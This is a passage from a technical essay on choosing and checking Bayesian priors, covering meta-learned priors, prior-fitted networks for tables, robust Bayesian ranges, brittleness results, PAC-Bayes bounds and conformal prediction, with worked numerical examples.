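Take the four inputs a, b, c and d again. Let ψ be the probability that the target is constant, shared equally between 0000 and 1111, and let the other 14 functions share 1 − ψ equally. Suppose that someone has complete records of 100 past tasks, of which 30 had the target 0000, 30 had 1111 and 40 had something else. Empirical Bayes sets ψ = 0.6. In a new task with zeros at a, b and c, the probability of a 0 at d is then

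0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4/14) ≈ 0.91.

The standard error of ψ is about 0.05, and changing ψ by that much changes the answer by less than two percentage points. Hierarchical Bayes with a flat prior on ψ also gives 0.91. The two methods differ when there are few tasks. If there are only two past tasks and both are constant, empirical Bayes sets ψ = 1 and assigns probability 1 to a 0 at d, while hierarchical Bayes assigns it 0.95.

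A hundred tasks are plenty to estimate one number, but the prediction also depends on the family of priors. Suppose that 20 of the 40 non-constant targets were 0001. Three zeros then occurred in 50 past tasks, and the label at d was 0 in only 30 of them, so the probability of 0 at d should be about 60%. The learner still assigns it 91%, because its family treats the 14 non-constant functions as equally likely. With only 16 functions, a family with a separate probability for each one would fix this. But with a thousand inputs there are about 10³⁰¹ functions, and hardly any of them will ever appear in a collection of tasks, so the family has to include an assumption about how their probabilities are related.

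A learner also can't use past tasks to learn about labels that nobody recorded. Suppose the 100 records contain only the labels at a, b and c, and all three agree in 66 of them. Under the family above, the three labels agree in a task with probability (1 + 6ψ)/7, so the estimate of ψ is again about 0.6 and the learner is again 91% sure about d. But the records would look the same if the label at d were an independent coin flip in every task, so the learner's confidence about d comes entirely from the family.

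### A weight prior learned across datasets

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) applies the same idea to the weights of a Bayesian neural network. The paper starts from neural processes, networks that train on many related tasks and learn to turn a small dataset directly into predictions. A neural process has only an implicit prior, and nobody can draw functions from it or evaluate it. The paper's model, the Bayesian neural network process, has an explicit prior in which each unit's incoming weights are jointly Gaussian, with means and covariances learned from the tasks.

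To learn that prior, one needs a posterior for every task, and running a sampler each time would be far too slow. Their model computes an approximate posterior r in one pass, layer by layer:

1. A helper network looks at each data point and proposes a value for every unit in the layer, along with a noise level that says how much the proposal should count.
2. If these proposals are treated as observations, the layer becomes a linear regression, so its posterior has an exact formula.
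3. The model draws weights from that posterior, computes the layer's outputs and moves on to the next layer. The last layer uses the real labels.

Training divides each task's data into a context set, which the model learns from, and a target set, which it must predict. It maximises the log probability of the target labels plus the variational objective L(r) on the context set. Since L(r) equals the log marginal likelihood minus the divergence of r from the exact posterior, raising it improves the prior and the inference together. The prediction term is the usual objective for neural processes, and Rochussen and Fortuin added L(r) to encourage accurate inference. Maximising L(r) alone would be a form of empirical Bayes, but they found it much harder to optimise. On step and sawtooth functions, training this way seemed unable to move the model away from the behaviour of the standard prior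 it started with.

The model learned priors from functions produced by several generators, including sawtooth waves, step functions and synthetic heart traces (ECGs). Functions drawn from these priors were almost indistinguishable by eye from the generators' own. A version with attention layers also learned a prior from MNIST images with some pixels hidden, treating each image as a function from pixel position to brightness, and many of its draws were recognisable digits. So a Gaussian prior on the weights can describe very particular kinds of function with suitable means and covariances. The problem with the standard prior is that nobody chose its means and covariances with any functions in mind.

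They also used the learned priors to test whether the quality of inference still matters when the prior is good. They compared six inference methods, including HMC and mean-field variational inference, on 16 test datasets for each of four problems. Three problems used functions from a Gaussian process, a step-function generator and a sawtooth generator, respectively. The fourth used longitude, latitude and temperature to predict rainfall over part of Europe centred on Switzerland. Its test datasets contained no observations from Switzerland itself, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior.

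The learned prior almost always gave better predictions than the standard one, whichever inference method Rochussen and Fortuin used. But the methods still differed considerably under the learned prior, and they conclude that a good prior doesn't remove the need for good inference. This supports treating the choice of prior and the approximation as separate sources of error. However, they fitted each prior together with their own inference method, using an objective that penalises priors for which that method is inaccurate, so the learned priors may suit it better than the others. The three synthetic problems also used the same generator for training and testing, which is the most favourable case for learning a prior.

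With few tasks, a flexible prior overfits, just as the estimate ψ = 1 did after two tasks. In one experiment, Rochussen and Fortuin predicted the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from size and weight. They learned the prior from two datasets, one of males and one of females, and tested it on infants. In another, they used a cell's gene activity to predict how specialised it is, training on ten datasets and testing on one. In both experiments, they varied the share of the prior that training could change and kept the rest at standard values. The best results came with 80% of the prior learnable for the abalone and 50% for the cells, while the fully learnable prior clearly overfitted the abalone data. The exact percentages mean little because each experiment had only one test task. Someone with two datasets would also have no reliable way to find the best share in advance.

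Rochussen and Fortuin say that their method needs several datasets and that choosing a prior for a single dataset remains unsolved. Gelada and Buckman were mostly discussing the single-dataset case, with a practitioner who uses a standard Gaussian prior.

### Simulators as priors

The population of tasks can be artificial. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) advocates prior-data fitted networks, which are trained only on artificial datasets and receive real data only at prediction time. A program draws a random task and a dataset from it, then hides one label, which the network must predict from the rest of the dataset. Training minimises the log loss on these hidden labels over millions of datasets.

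This teaches the network to do Bayesian prediction without computing a posterior. Suppose the program draws functions on four inputs from the second learner's prior, shows the labels at a, b and c, and hides the one at d. Among the many cases where the three visible labels are 0, the hidden label is also 0 in seven out of eight, so the network minimizes its average loss by giving 0 a probability of 7/8, which is the posterior predictive. In general, the average loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the exact posterior predictive and the network's answer. The program that generates the datasets therefore defines the prior, so changing the prior requires changing the program.

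Müller and colleagues stress that this method needs only the ability to generate examples, whereas MCMC and variational inference usually need formulas for the prior and the likelihood. Their main example is TabPFN, a network for tables such as patient records. Its simulator draws a random structural causal model, a graph in which each node is a noisy function of the nodes that feed into it, and takes the features and the target from randomly chosen nodes. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of simulated datasets at about 130 million. Müller and colleagues report that on tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN predicted better in five seconds than any of the older methods after four hours of tuning.

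Such networks are now among the best methods for tables. One model, described in *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026), was trained only on simulated tables and in November 2026 ranked fourth of 109 entries on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real datasets. These results show that a prior somebody wrote as a program can suit a wide range of real tasks. But the prior's developers had real tables to guide them, and keeping the simulators that do well on real benchmarks is an informal kind of empirical Bayes.

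A trained network only approximates its simulator's posterior predictive. Müller and colleagues give a simple example where the approximation fails. If the tasks are coins with an unknown chance of heads, a learner should be more confident that the next flip will be heads after ten heads in a row than after one. The original architecture makes the same prediction in both cases because it cannot count identical examples.

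Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured the approximation error more broadly. They trained a current architecture on tasks whose labels came from a small Bayesian neural network, and compared its predictions with careful MCMC sampling from the same prior. The sampler was slightly better, mostly because of a few inputs. They also trained several networks independently on a simulator too complicated for MCMC. On real tables, two such networks still chose different labels for about 8% of test points after the largest amount of training. The networks shared the same prior, so this disagreement came from training. Averaging their predictions improved the log score by about 2 to 3%.

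So for these networks the second substitution, of r for the posterior of q, is fairly harmless. To describe the first, Hülskamp and colleagues divide the real tasks into a fraction λ that the simulator could produce, perhaps with the wrong frequency, and a fraction 1 − λ that it could never produce. The network's average excess loss over someone who knows each task's true label probabilities is then

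coverage + λ (approximation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support.

Coverage is the divergence between a real task and the closest one that the simulator can produce. Context is the loss that remains even with exact inference, because each dataset is finite. Transport is positive if real tasks tend to be ones the network handles poorly, and negative if they tend to be ones it handles well. The off-support term compares the network with that closest task, and it can also be negative because networks sometimes generalise beyond their simulator. Three of the five terms (coverage, transport and off-support) come from the mismatch between the simulator and Pr(f | C), and Hülskamp and colleagues say nobody has yet measured them.

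### What happens when the simulator changes

Researchers can still measure the effect of the prior by changing the simulator while keeping the network the same. Most report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

*Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on data from simulators they had not been trained on. A network trained on causal models had an AUC of 0.751 on data from "extra trees", a simulator based on randomised decision trees, while a network trained on that simulator scored 0.871. The differences were smaller on real tables, where networks trained on a single simulator scored between 0.831 and 0.857 and one trained on the best mixture of simulators scored 0.870. Log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, varied more. It was 0.52 for the network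 trained on single decision trees and 0.40 for the one trained on the best mixture, a difference of about 0.18 bits per label.

*Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) contains the most informative comparison for anyone who hopes to learn Pr(f) from real tasks. Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues trained the same small network on 250,000 tasks from each of 11 priors and tested it on 16 real tasks. Nine of the priors were simulators, and the other two drew tasks from a collection of real tables. The table gives six of the 11 results.

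| Source of the training tasks | Mean AUC on real tasks |
|---|---|
| Random networks and Gaussian processes (TICL) | 0.866 |
| Mixture of causal models (TabICL) | 0.865 |
| Random networks (TabPFN, first version) | 0.852 |
| Real tables, with a random column as the target | 0.844 |
| Causal models built from trees (TabICL) | 0.836 |
| Real tables, with their original targets | 0.781 |

The prior made from real tasks came last. Türkmen and colleagues think this was due to a lack of variety, since a limited number of tables with fixed targets gives the network many versions of the same few problems. Predicting a random column instead turns each table into several problems, and this raised the AUC by 0.063, even though people rarely want to predict a random column. A collection of real tasks is a sample from Pr(f | C), and a prior that closely follows a small sample misses most of the population.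 They also found that similarity to real tables, as measured by summary statistics, only partly predicted performance. One simulator whose tables were very unlike real ones still scored 0.846.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, used a similar design with only 40,000 simulated datasets per prior and found much larger differences. The AUC on TabArena tasks ranged from 0.576 for the first TabPFN simulator to 0.834 for one that combines several kinds of mechanism in each task. Bouadi and colleagues attribute the differences to the prior alone, but the network that scored 0.576 may have had too little training to learn its prior's predictions. A version of the same simulator scored 0.852 in Türkmen and colleagues' experiment, which had six times as many training tasks and somewhat different test tasks. The 0.576 is therefore poor evidence about the prior itself.

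Simulators can also go wrong in a way that a prior on functions alone cannot. A causal simulator produces both the features and the labels from the same random graph, so the features are evidence about which function is the target, whereas in the usual setup the inputs carry no such information. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that networks can therefore learn from rows without labels. They also show that if the simulator can't produce anything like the real table, the posterior may favour tasks that match the table's features well at the expense of its labels.

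### A prior from one large task

Practitioners more often have one very large dataset than hundreds of related ones. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) builds a prior from such a dataset by fitting a Gaussian to the posterior over the weights after training on the large source task, then using that Gaussian as the weight prior for a smaller downstream task. The method's success depends on whether the Gaussian's covariance captures the key directions in the source task's loss surface, which describes how the training loss changes with the weights. These priors improved downstream performance and reduced the data needed, and Bayesian averaging added a further gain. Ordinary transfer learning, which uses the pre-trained weights only as a starting point, was sometimes so badly calibrated that its likelihood was worse than that of a Bayesian network trained from scratch.

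However, a posterior from one task describes uncertainty about that task's function, and a prior for the next task should describe how functions vary between tasks. Suppose a million photographs determine a weight to within 0.001, but its best value differs by about 0.3 from one task to another. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.001 would hold the weight near a value that is probably wrong for the new task. The prior has to be wider, but a single source task contains no information about how much wider.

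### Whether this gives access to Pr(f)

All these methods estimate something more limited than the distribution Gelada and Buckman had in mind. Somebody chooses which tasks to collect or simulate, which brings back the reference class problem. The family of priors may fail to represent how the tasks vary, as when it gave 0001 no more probability than the other non-constant functions. The next task may also come from a different population.

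The last of these can make a learned prior worse than a vague one. *Per-Bundle Statistical Limits and Learned-Prior Inversion in Multiplexed X-ray Imaging* (2026) describes a network trained on a narrow range of phantoms (stand-ins for the human body) in which one of the quantities it had to estimate was nearly always high. On data from another source, the network kept giving high values for X-rays that had passed through air and lung, where those values were badly wrong. The paper concludes that a concentrated prior that doesn't match is worse than no prior.

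However, one can check the consequences of these choices on tasks held back from training. Take the population in which 0001 is common, and suppose that 50 held-out tasks have zeros at a, b and c. The learner predicts that about 46 of them will have a 0 at d, but only about 30 do. If its family were right, the count would rarely differ from 46 by more than four, so the mistake is obvious. A practitioner with a single dataset can't make this check, because one draw from Pr(f | C) doesn't show how often targets of each kind occur. The check is less good at finding small errors, since 50 tasks would not reliably distinguish a true frequency of 91% from one of 88%.

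The check can miss differences between priors if it scores only one prediction at a time. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) is about choosing batches of candidate drug molecules, which requires knowing how the molecules' unknown properties depend on each other. It compares several priors on simulated functions, including one that a network had learned from random draws of the same kind. The priors performed about equally well when scored on one prediction at a time, but only those that suited the functions did well when scored on joint predictions for several inputs. Similarly, the two learners in the four-input example agree about each individual label before seeing any data, but disagree about how the labels go together.

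A set of tasks also stops being held out once someone uses it to choose the prior. Zhang and colleagues selected their mixture of simulators partly by its results on the TabRepo collection. Their later win on TabRepo is therefore weaker evidence than their wins on two other collections, although some datasets appear in more than one of the three.

Held-out tasks from the same population can't show how well a prior will do on a different population, but choosing carefully what to hold out can help. If a clinic has mole photographs from five hospitals, it can learn the prior from four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each hospital. This tests the prior on the kind of change that occurs when a sixth hospital starts using the program, but not on a new type of camera that none of the five hospitals uses.

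## What can be claimed without the true prior

With a single dataset, q(f) remains a choice, so a careful report has to consider other priors or rely on a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior.

### A range of answers from a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors, and reports the lowest and highest posterior probability that they give. A common choice is the contamination class, which Peter Huber used for this purpose in 1973. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, recommend it as a way to model doubt about a prior. It contains every prior of the form

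(1 − e) q + e s,

where q is the working prior, s is any prior at all, and e is the amount of error in q that one thinks possible.

Let A be a set of functions, such as those with label 0 at d. Let S_A be the average likelihood that s gives to the data through functions in A, Σ p(D | f) s(f), and let S_B be the same sum over the functions outside A. The posterior probability of A is then

[(1 − e) q(D) q(A | D) + e S_A] / [(1 − e) q(D) + e (S_A + S_B)].

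To make this as large as possible, s should put all its probability on the best-fitting function in A. To make it as small as possible, s should put everything on the best-fitting function outside A. Writing L(A) and L(not A) for the likelihoods of those two functions gives

upper = [(1 − e) q(D) q(A | D) + e L(A)] / [(1 − e) q(D) + e L(A)],

lower = (1 − e) q(D) q(A | D) / [(1 − e) q(D) + e L(not A)].

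*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) states Huber's formulas in an equivalent form.

In the four-input example, the second learner's prior gives three zeros a probability of 2/7 and then a 0 at d a probability of 7/8. With e = 0.1, (1 − e) q(D) is about 0.257, and both best-fitting functions have likelihood 1. The lower probability of a 0 at d is 0.225/0.357 = 0.63, and the upper is 0.325/0.357 = 0.91. The learner can report "between 63% and 91%" without claiming that q is the true prior. It only has to assume that Pr(f) lies somewhere in the class, which nobody can verify either but is a much weaker assumption.

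The data widen the range of probabilities that the class gives to a 0 at d. Before any labels arrive, the range is 0.45 to 0.55. After one zero it is 0.58 to 0.77, and after two it is 0.61 to 0.85. The range widens because each new label lowers q(D), while the most extreme s still fits every label perfectly.

### Why the range spreads towards 0 and 1

When labels contain no errors and some function fits the data with either label at the new input, the width of the range is

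e / [(1 − e) q(D) + e].

The range is therefore narrow only if e is small compared with q(D), and q(D) is tiny for any large dataset. Suppose a learner predicts 1,000 labels in turn and gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. Then q(D) is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the range is narrower than 0.1 only if e is below about 10⁻⁴⁷. With e = 0.1, the range is practically 0 to 1, even though the learner has been predicting well.

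This does not happen in every problem. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100, and q is flat in the chance of heads. Even with e = 0.1, the probability that the coin favours heads stays above 0.999, because the data are much less probable under any chance below 1/2 than under a chance of 0.7. But a flexible class of functions always contains one that fits every observation and gives the other label at an unseen input.

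Restricting s can keep the range narrow. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, considers an unknown number with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 2, measured once with noise of variance 1, and allows only contaminations that leave the prior with a single peak at 0. The table shows the ranges for the probability of the usual 95% interval when e = 0.1, beside the ranges from Huber's formulas for arbitrary s.

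| Measurement | Arbitrary s | Single peak at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

The ranges are wider for a measurement of 3 because it is further from the prior mean. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) describes the general pattern, in which sets built around one prior become less precise when the data conflict with that prior.

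For functions of an image, nobody has an equally natural restriction, so people use a short list of priors. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, builds a "credal" Bayesian neural network for CIFAR-10 from ten networks whose zero-mean weight priors have standard deviations from 0.1 to 3. The method averages over 20 weight samples from each network and treats every mixture of the ten predictions as possible. It then chooses the class whose lowest probability among the ten is highest. With exact inference, any mixture of the ten priors would give a prediction inside this set. But the priors differ only in scale, which hardly affected accuracy in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments, so agreement among the ten networks is weak evidence that the choice of prior doesn't matter.

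### Brittleness

In the four-input example, a small enough e makes the range as narrow as one likes. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe conditions under which no change to the model is small enough to be harmless. They start with a family of probability distributions for the data and a prior over that family. They then let each distribution be replaced by any other within a distance α, where α limits how much the probability of any event can change. Their theorem needs two main conditions, besides some technical ones:

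- One observes each data point only to within a distance δ.
- As δ shrinks to zero, so does the largest probability that any distribution in the family gives to a ball of radius δ. Most models for continuous data satisfy this.

Then for every α above zero there is a resolution δ fine enough that the posterior estimates cover the whole range of values possible under the original prior. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), a longer paper by the same researchers, proves this result.

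For example, suppose someone estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from a single observation, 1/2. Under the original model and a uniform prior on its parameter θ, the posterior estimate is 1/2. Suppose the model is then changed so that every distribution with θ below 0.999 has a very narrow gap around 1/2, where its density is a billionth of what it was. This changes the probability of any event by only a tiny amount. But the observation falls in the gap, so it practically rules out those distributions, and the estimate moves close to 1.

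A second theorem concerns someone who fixes only finitely many features of the prior. Suppose the prior specifies how the first k moments of the unknown distribution are distributed (the mean, the average square and so on), and leaves everything else open. The prior estimate of the mean is 1/2. After one observation, the highest possible posterior estimate is at least

1 − 10.9 (0.74kδ)^(1/(2k+1)).

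With k = 1 and a data point known to within a billionth, this is 0.99. With k = 10, it exceeds 1/2 only if δ is below about 10⁻²⁹, a precision no instrument can achieve. Owhadi and colleagues accept that at a fixed resolution this brittleness seems to disappear once k is large enough, and they say that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

The main reply, Wallstrom and Higdon's *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (2013), came within months. It accepts the mathematics but objects that the extreme models depend on the observed data. Its example has four data points between 0.15 and 0.40, for which a simple model gives an estimate of 0.26. To push the estimate close to 1, one has to cut notches at exactly those four points in nearly every distribution. Under the few distributions without notches, the probability of getting four points that low is about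 10⁻³⁸. One could place the notches only after seeing the data, and even then nobody would believe in them.

Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis altogether. They also examine the effect of limiting how much the models may disagree about the probability of the data. If all models give the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior and nothing can be learned. In their example, the highest estimate is then 1/2. It rises to 0.8 if the probability may range from half to twice a reference value, and to 0.99 if the factor is ten instead of two. If each observation's probability may vary by 1% either way, their formula gives 0.88 after 100 observations and 0.9999 after 500. Learning requires models that assign the data different probabilities, but those differences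 also allow the worst prior to distort the estimate.

The statistician Larry Wasserman still thought these challenges to Bayesian inference were unanswered, according to *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013). Michael Evans, reviewing a companion paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, was less worried. He argues that every real measurement has finite accuracy, and suggests asking whether a paradox still arises when everything is finite. He also thinks the set of priors may be too large to be informative.

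I think Wallstrom and Higdon are right about the notches, and their objection also applies to the contamination class. To reach 0 or 1 after 1,000 labels, s has to put all its probability on a function that happens to match all 1,000, and nobody would have chosen that s in advance. Evans's test doesn't remove this problem, because the contamination range spreads towards 0 and 1 even with finitely many inputs and labels. The extreme range shows that the data alone do not determine the answer at an unseen input, but not that reasonable people would disagree about it.

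### Imprecise probability and the Bayesian answer

A range can summarize what several people might believe, or it can be one person's whole opinion. The theory of imprecise probability takes the latter view. On that view, the second learner would pay up to 0.63 for a ticket on label 0 at d, sell one for 0.91 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Pericchi cites Peter Walley's proof that such a person can be coherent, so de Finetti's argument against inconsistent prices doesn't show that anyone must have a single price.

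The case for ranges is strongest when there is little prior knowledge. Martin holds that someone completely ignorant of a hypothesis should put its probability "between 0 and 1", and would rather give up precise probabilities than the requirement that a method seldom gives strong support to false hypotheses. But if one starts from complete ignorance, the data usually don't narrow the range. If the set contains every prior, three zeros leave the probability of a 0 at d anywhere from 0 to 1, since some priors put everything on 0000 and others on 0001. Pericchi describes "near-ignorance" sets as a compromise. For an unknown number, such a set might contain a prior centred at each possible value, all with the same shape and width. This set favours no location before the data but still gives a useful range afterwards, though someone has to choose the width.

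The Bayesian answer relies on the axioms of rational preference. In the version Sosa and colleagues present, one axiom requires every event to be exactly as likely as some standard event, such as a particular result on an ideal roulette wheel. That makes every degree of belief a single number. They compare degrees of belief to lengths, which we treat as exact numbers although rulers have limited accuracy. Defenders of imprecise probability reject this axiom, so the other axioms cannot settle the dispute.

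A more practical Bayesian argument is that people have to act. Suppose a doctor orders a further test whenever the probability of label 1 exceeds 20%. The doctor would not test based on the second learner's 12.5%, but the range from 9% to 37% doesn't settle the decision because it includes values on both sides of 20%. A Bayesian would put probabilities on the priors in the set and average over them, which again yields a single prior. The doctor then has an answer, but the new probabilities need a justification just as q did. I would report the range as well as the average, because the range shows that the decision depends on the prior.

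### Priors that look equally reasonable

A more useful sensitivity analysis considers only alternatives that a sensible person might have chosen. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, search for such alternatives by starting from the kernel someone used and letting it vary more and more until a decision based on the result changes. Then they ask whether the user could have told the original prior from the altered one. For functions of one variable, they plot random functions from each prior side by side, generated from the same random numbers so that any visible difference comes from the kernels. They also measure the distance between the priors at the observed inputs and compare it with the uncertainty in the original kernel's fitted settings.

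In one example, a Gaussian process predicts a hospital patient's heart rate an hour and a half ahead, and an alarm sounds if the 95th percentile of the prediction exceeds 130 beats per minute. The patient's heart rate was rising when the data ended. The alarm did not sound under the original kernel, but changing the kernel's spectral density, which describes how much the functions vary at each frequency, by at most 24% set it off. Random functions drawn from the two priors looked much alike. When the data ended with a falling heart rate instead, the kernel that reversed the decision was visibly different from the original, so the search for alternative kernels found no problem.

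Another example uses Rasmussen and Williams's model of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, fitted to data up to 2003. The level passed 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations from the model's prediction. Stephenson and colleagues slightly stretched the time axis of the kernel, leaving the yearly cycle unchanged, and obtained a prior that predicted 415. Functions drawn from this prior were almost indistinguishable from those drawn from the original. Someone with the same beliefs in 2003 could therefore have chosen a slightly different prior to express them and made a very different forecast.

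They also tested a kernel derived from infinitely wide neural networks, which classified handwritten digits after training on 1,000 images. For each of 1,000 test images, they found a slightly altered kernel that changed the predicted digit. This is weaker evidence about reasonable disagreement, because nobody can judge random functions of an image by eye. They tested similarity only by the distance between covariances, and they presented the altered kernels as the work of a malicious actor.

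In an artificial example, the prior had to change visibly before predictions among closely spaced data moved by 0.01, while an imperceptible change was enough to move predictions beyond the data by that much. Gelada and Buckman demand evidence that q is a good prior, whereas this kind of search only tests whether a particular conclusion depends on a choice that the user had no reason to make. It can show that a conclusion is fragile, but Stephenson and colleagues stress that it can't certify that one is robust, since the search may have missed a kernel that would change the conclusion.

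### A bound on error that holds for any prior

PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct") reject the premise that q must be close to Pr(f) to be useful. Melev and Kauermann trace them to David McAllester's work from 1998 onwards. In one standard version, someone fixes q without looking at the data and draws n examples independently from a single distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the examples, every distribution r over functions satisfies

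true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(r, q) + ln(2√n/η)) / (2n)].

Each error is the proportion of wrong labels, averaged over functions drawn from r, and the divergence uses natural logarithms. Pr(f) doesn't appear in the bound. The distribution r can also be any approximation, so the bound covers the second substitution as well as the first.

When r is the exact posterior and the labels contain no errors, the training error is zero and KL(r, q) is ln(1/q(D)). The learner that gave each of 1,000 correct labels a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of about 105, so with η = 0.05 the bound on its average error on new examples is about 24%. The contamination class gives no guarantee for the same learner because its range concerns the label at one particular input, not the average error.

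A bad prior makes the bound loose but never false. Under a uniform prior over functions with two labels, the divergence is n ln 2 if no input occurs twice, so the bound never falls below 59%, which is worse than guessing. Neural networks can easily have the same problem. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the mean of each under r is one prior standard deviation from its prior mean. That alone adds 500,000 to the divergence. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the error is then above 200%, even if the network predicts well.

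The guarantee also fails if someone adjusts q after looking at the same examples. The usual remedy is to choose q using one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover photographs from a new hospital either, because they come from a different distribution.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels for each new input and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. A simple version works as follows:

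1. Train any model, and set aside n labelled examples that it has not seen.
2. Give each of these examples a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the set-aside examples and the new one are exchangeable, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. The reason is that the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the new score is among the lowest 90 of 100 with probability 0.9. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

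This argument doesn't depend on the prior, the likelihood or the quality of the inference. It does need the examples to be exchangeable, which is a judgment about cases within one task and doesn't require a population of tasks. A bad prior makes the sets uninformative, but they remain valid. Under the uniform prior over functions, both labels always have a score of 1/2 at a new input, so every set contains both. With the very narrow Gaussian process kernel, predictions away from the data are close to zero, so the intervals have to be wide enough to cover 90% of the values that occur.

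The 90% is an average over datasets and new cases, not a probability for the case at hand. Suppose the clinic's sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 45% of the rest. The average is 90%, but sets for patients in the smaller group miss the right diagnosis more often than they include it. Sometimes the set itself shows that 90% is wrong for that case. A set that contains both "harmless" and "suspicious" is certain to include the answer, while an empty set, which the procedure can also produce, is certain to miss it.

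One can calibrate separately for each group if each has enough examples, but not for each individual input, such as a single photograph. With continuous inputs, no input occurs twice, so the data can't rule out that labels behave differently at any particular input. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every input without further assumptions would have to give prediction sets too large to be useful.

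The clinic can use both guarantees without the true prior, but they measure how often a procedure errs, not how probable it is that f* gives a certain label here. Gelada and Buckman's complaint about calling a network's output epistemic uncertainty therefore still applies. They would probably be content with using the guarantees this way, since it treats a Bayesian neural network as one more source of scores. Wasserman likes Bayesian procedures with good frequentist properties, and calls using them "frequentist inference in Bayesian clothing".

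### Checking the data that a prior generates

A practitioner can also gather evidence about q directly, as Gelada and Buckman ask. In a prior predictive check, the practitioner draws a function from q, uses the likelihood to generate labels from it, and repeats this many times. The simulated datasets follow the distribution q(D), with D now unknown. The practitioner then compares them with what is known about the problem. If dermatologists know that about a tenth of moles are suspicious, and nearly every simulated dataset puts almost all the photographs in one class, q is a poor description of their knowledge. The random networks that Tran and colleagues drew would fail this check because they gave nearly all digits the same label.

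After the data arrive, one can check how surprising they are under q. In Sivaganesan's example, the prior and the noise together have a variance of 3, so the probability of a measurement at least 1 away from zero is 56%, at least 3 away is 8%, and at least 6 away is 0.05%. Evans recommends first checking whether any distribution in the model could plausibly have produced the data, and only then whether the truth seems to lie in the tails of the prior. Evans adds that conclusions are highly sensitive to the prior precisely when it conflicts with the data, so checking for conflict can also reveal this sensitivity.

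A check on a prior can only find problems that affect the feature it examines. In the four-input example, a check on how often all four labels agree can distinguish the two learners' priors, but a check on single labels can't. All four labels agree in 1/8 of the datasets simulated from the uniform prior and in 1/2 of those simulated from the other, so someone who knows that constant functions are common would reject the uniform prior.

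Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. The two carbon dioxide priors passed nearly the same visual check and gave different forecasts for 2019. If someone changes q after a failed check against the data, the new prior depends on those data, so a PAC-Bayes bound that uses it needs fresh examples.
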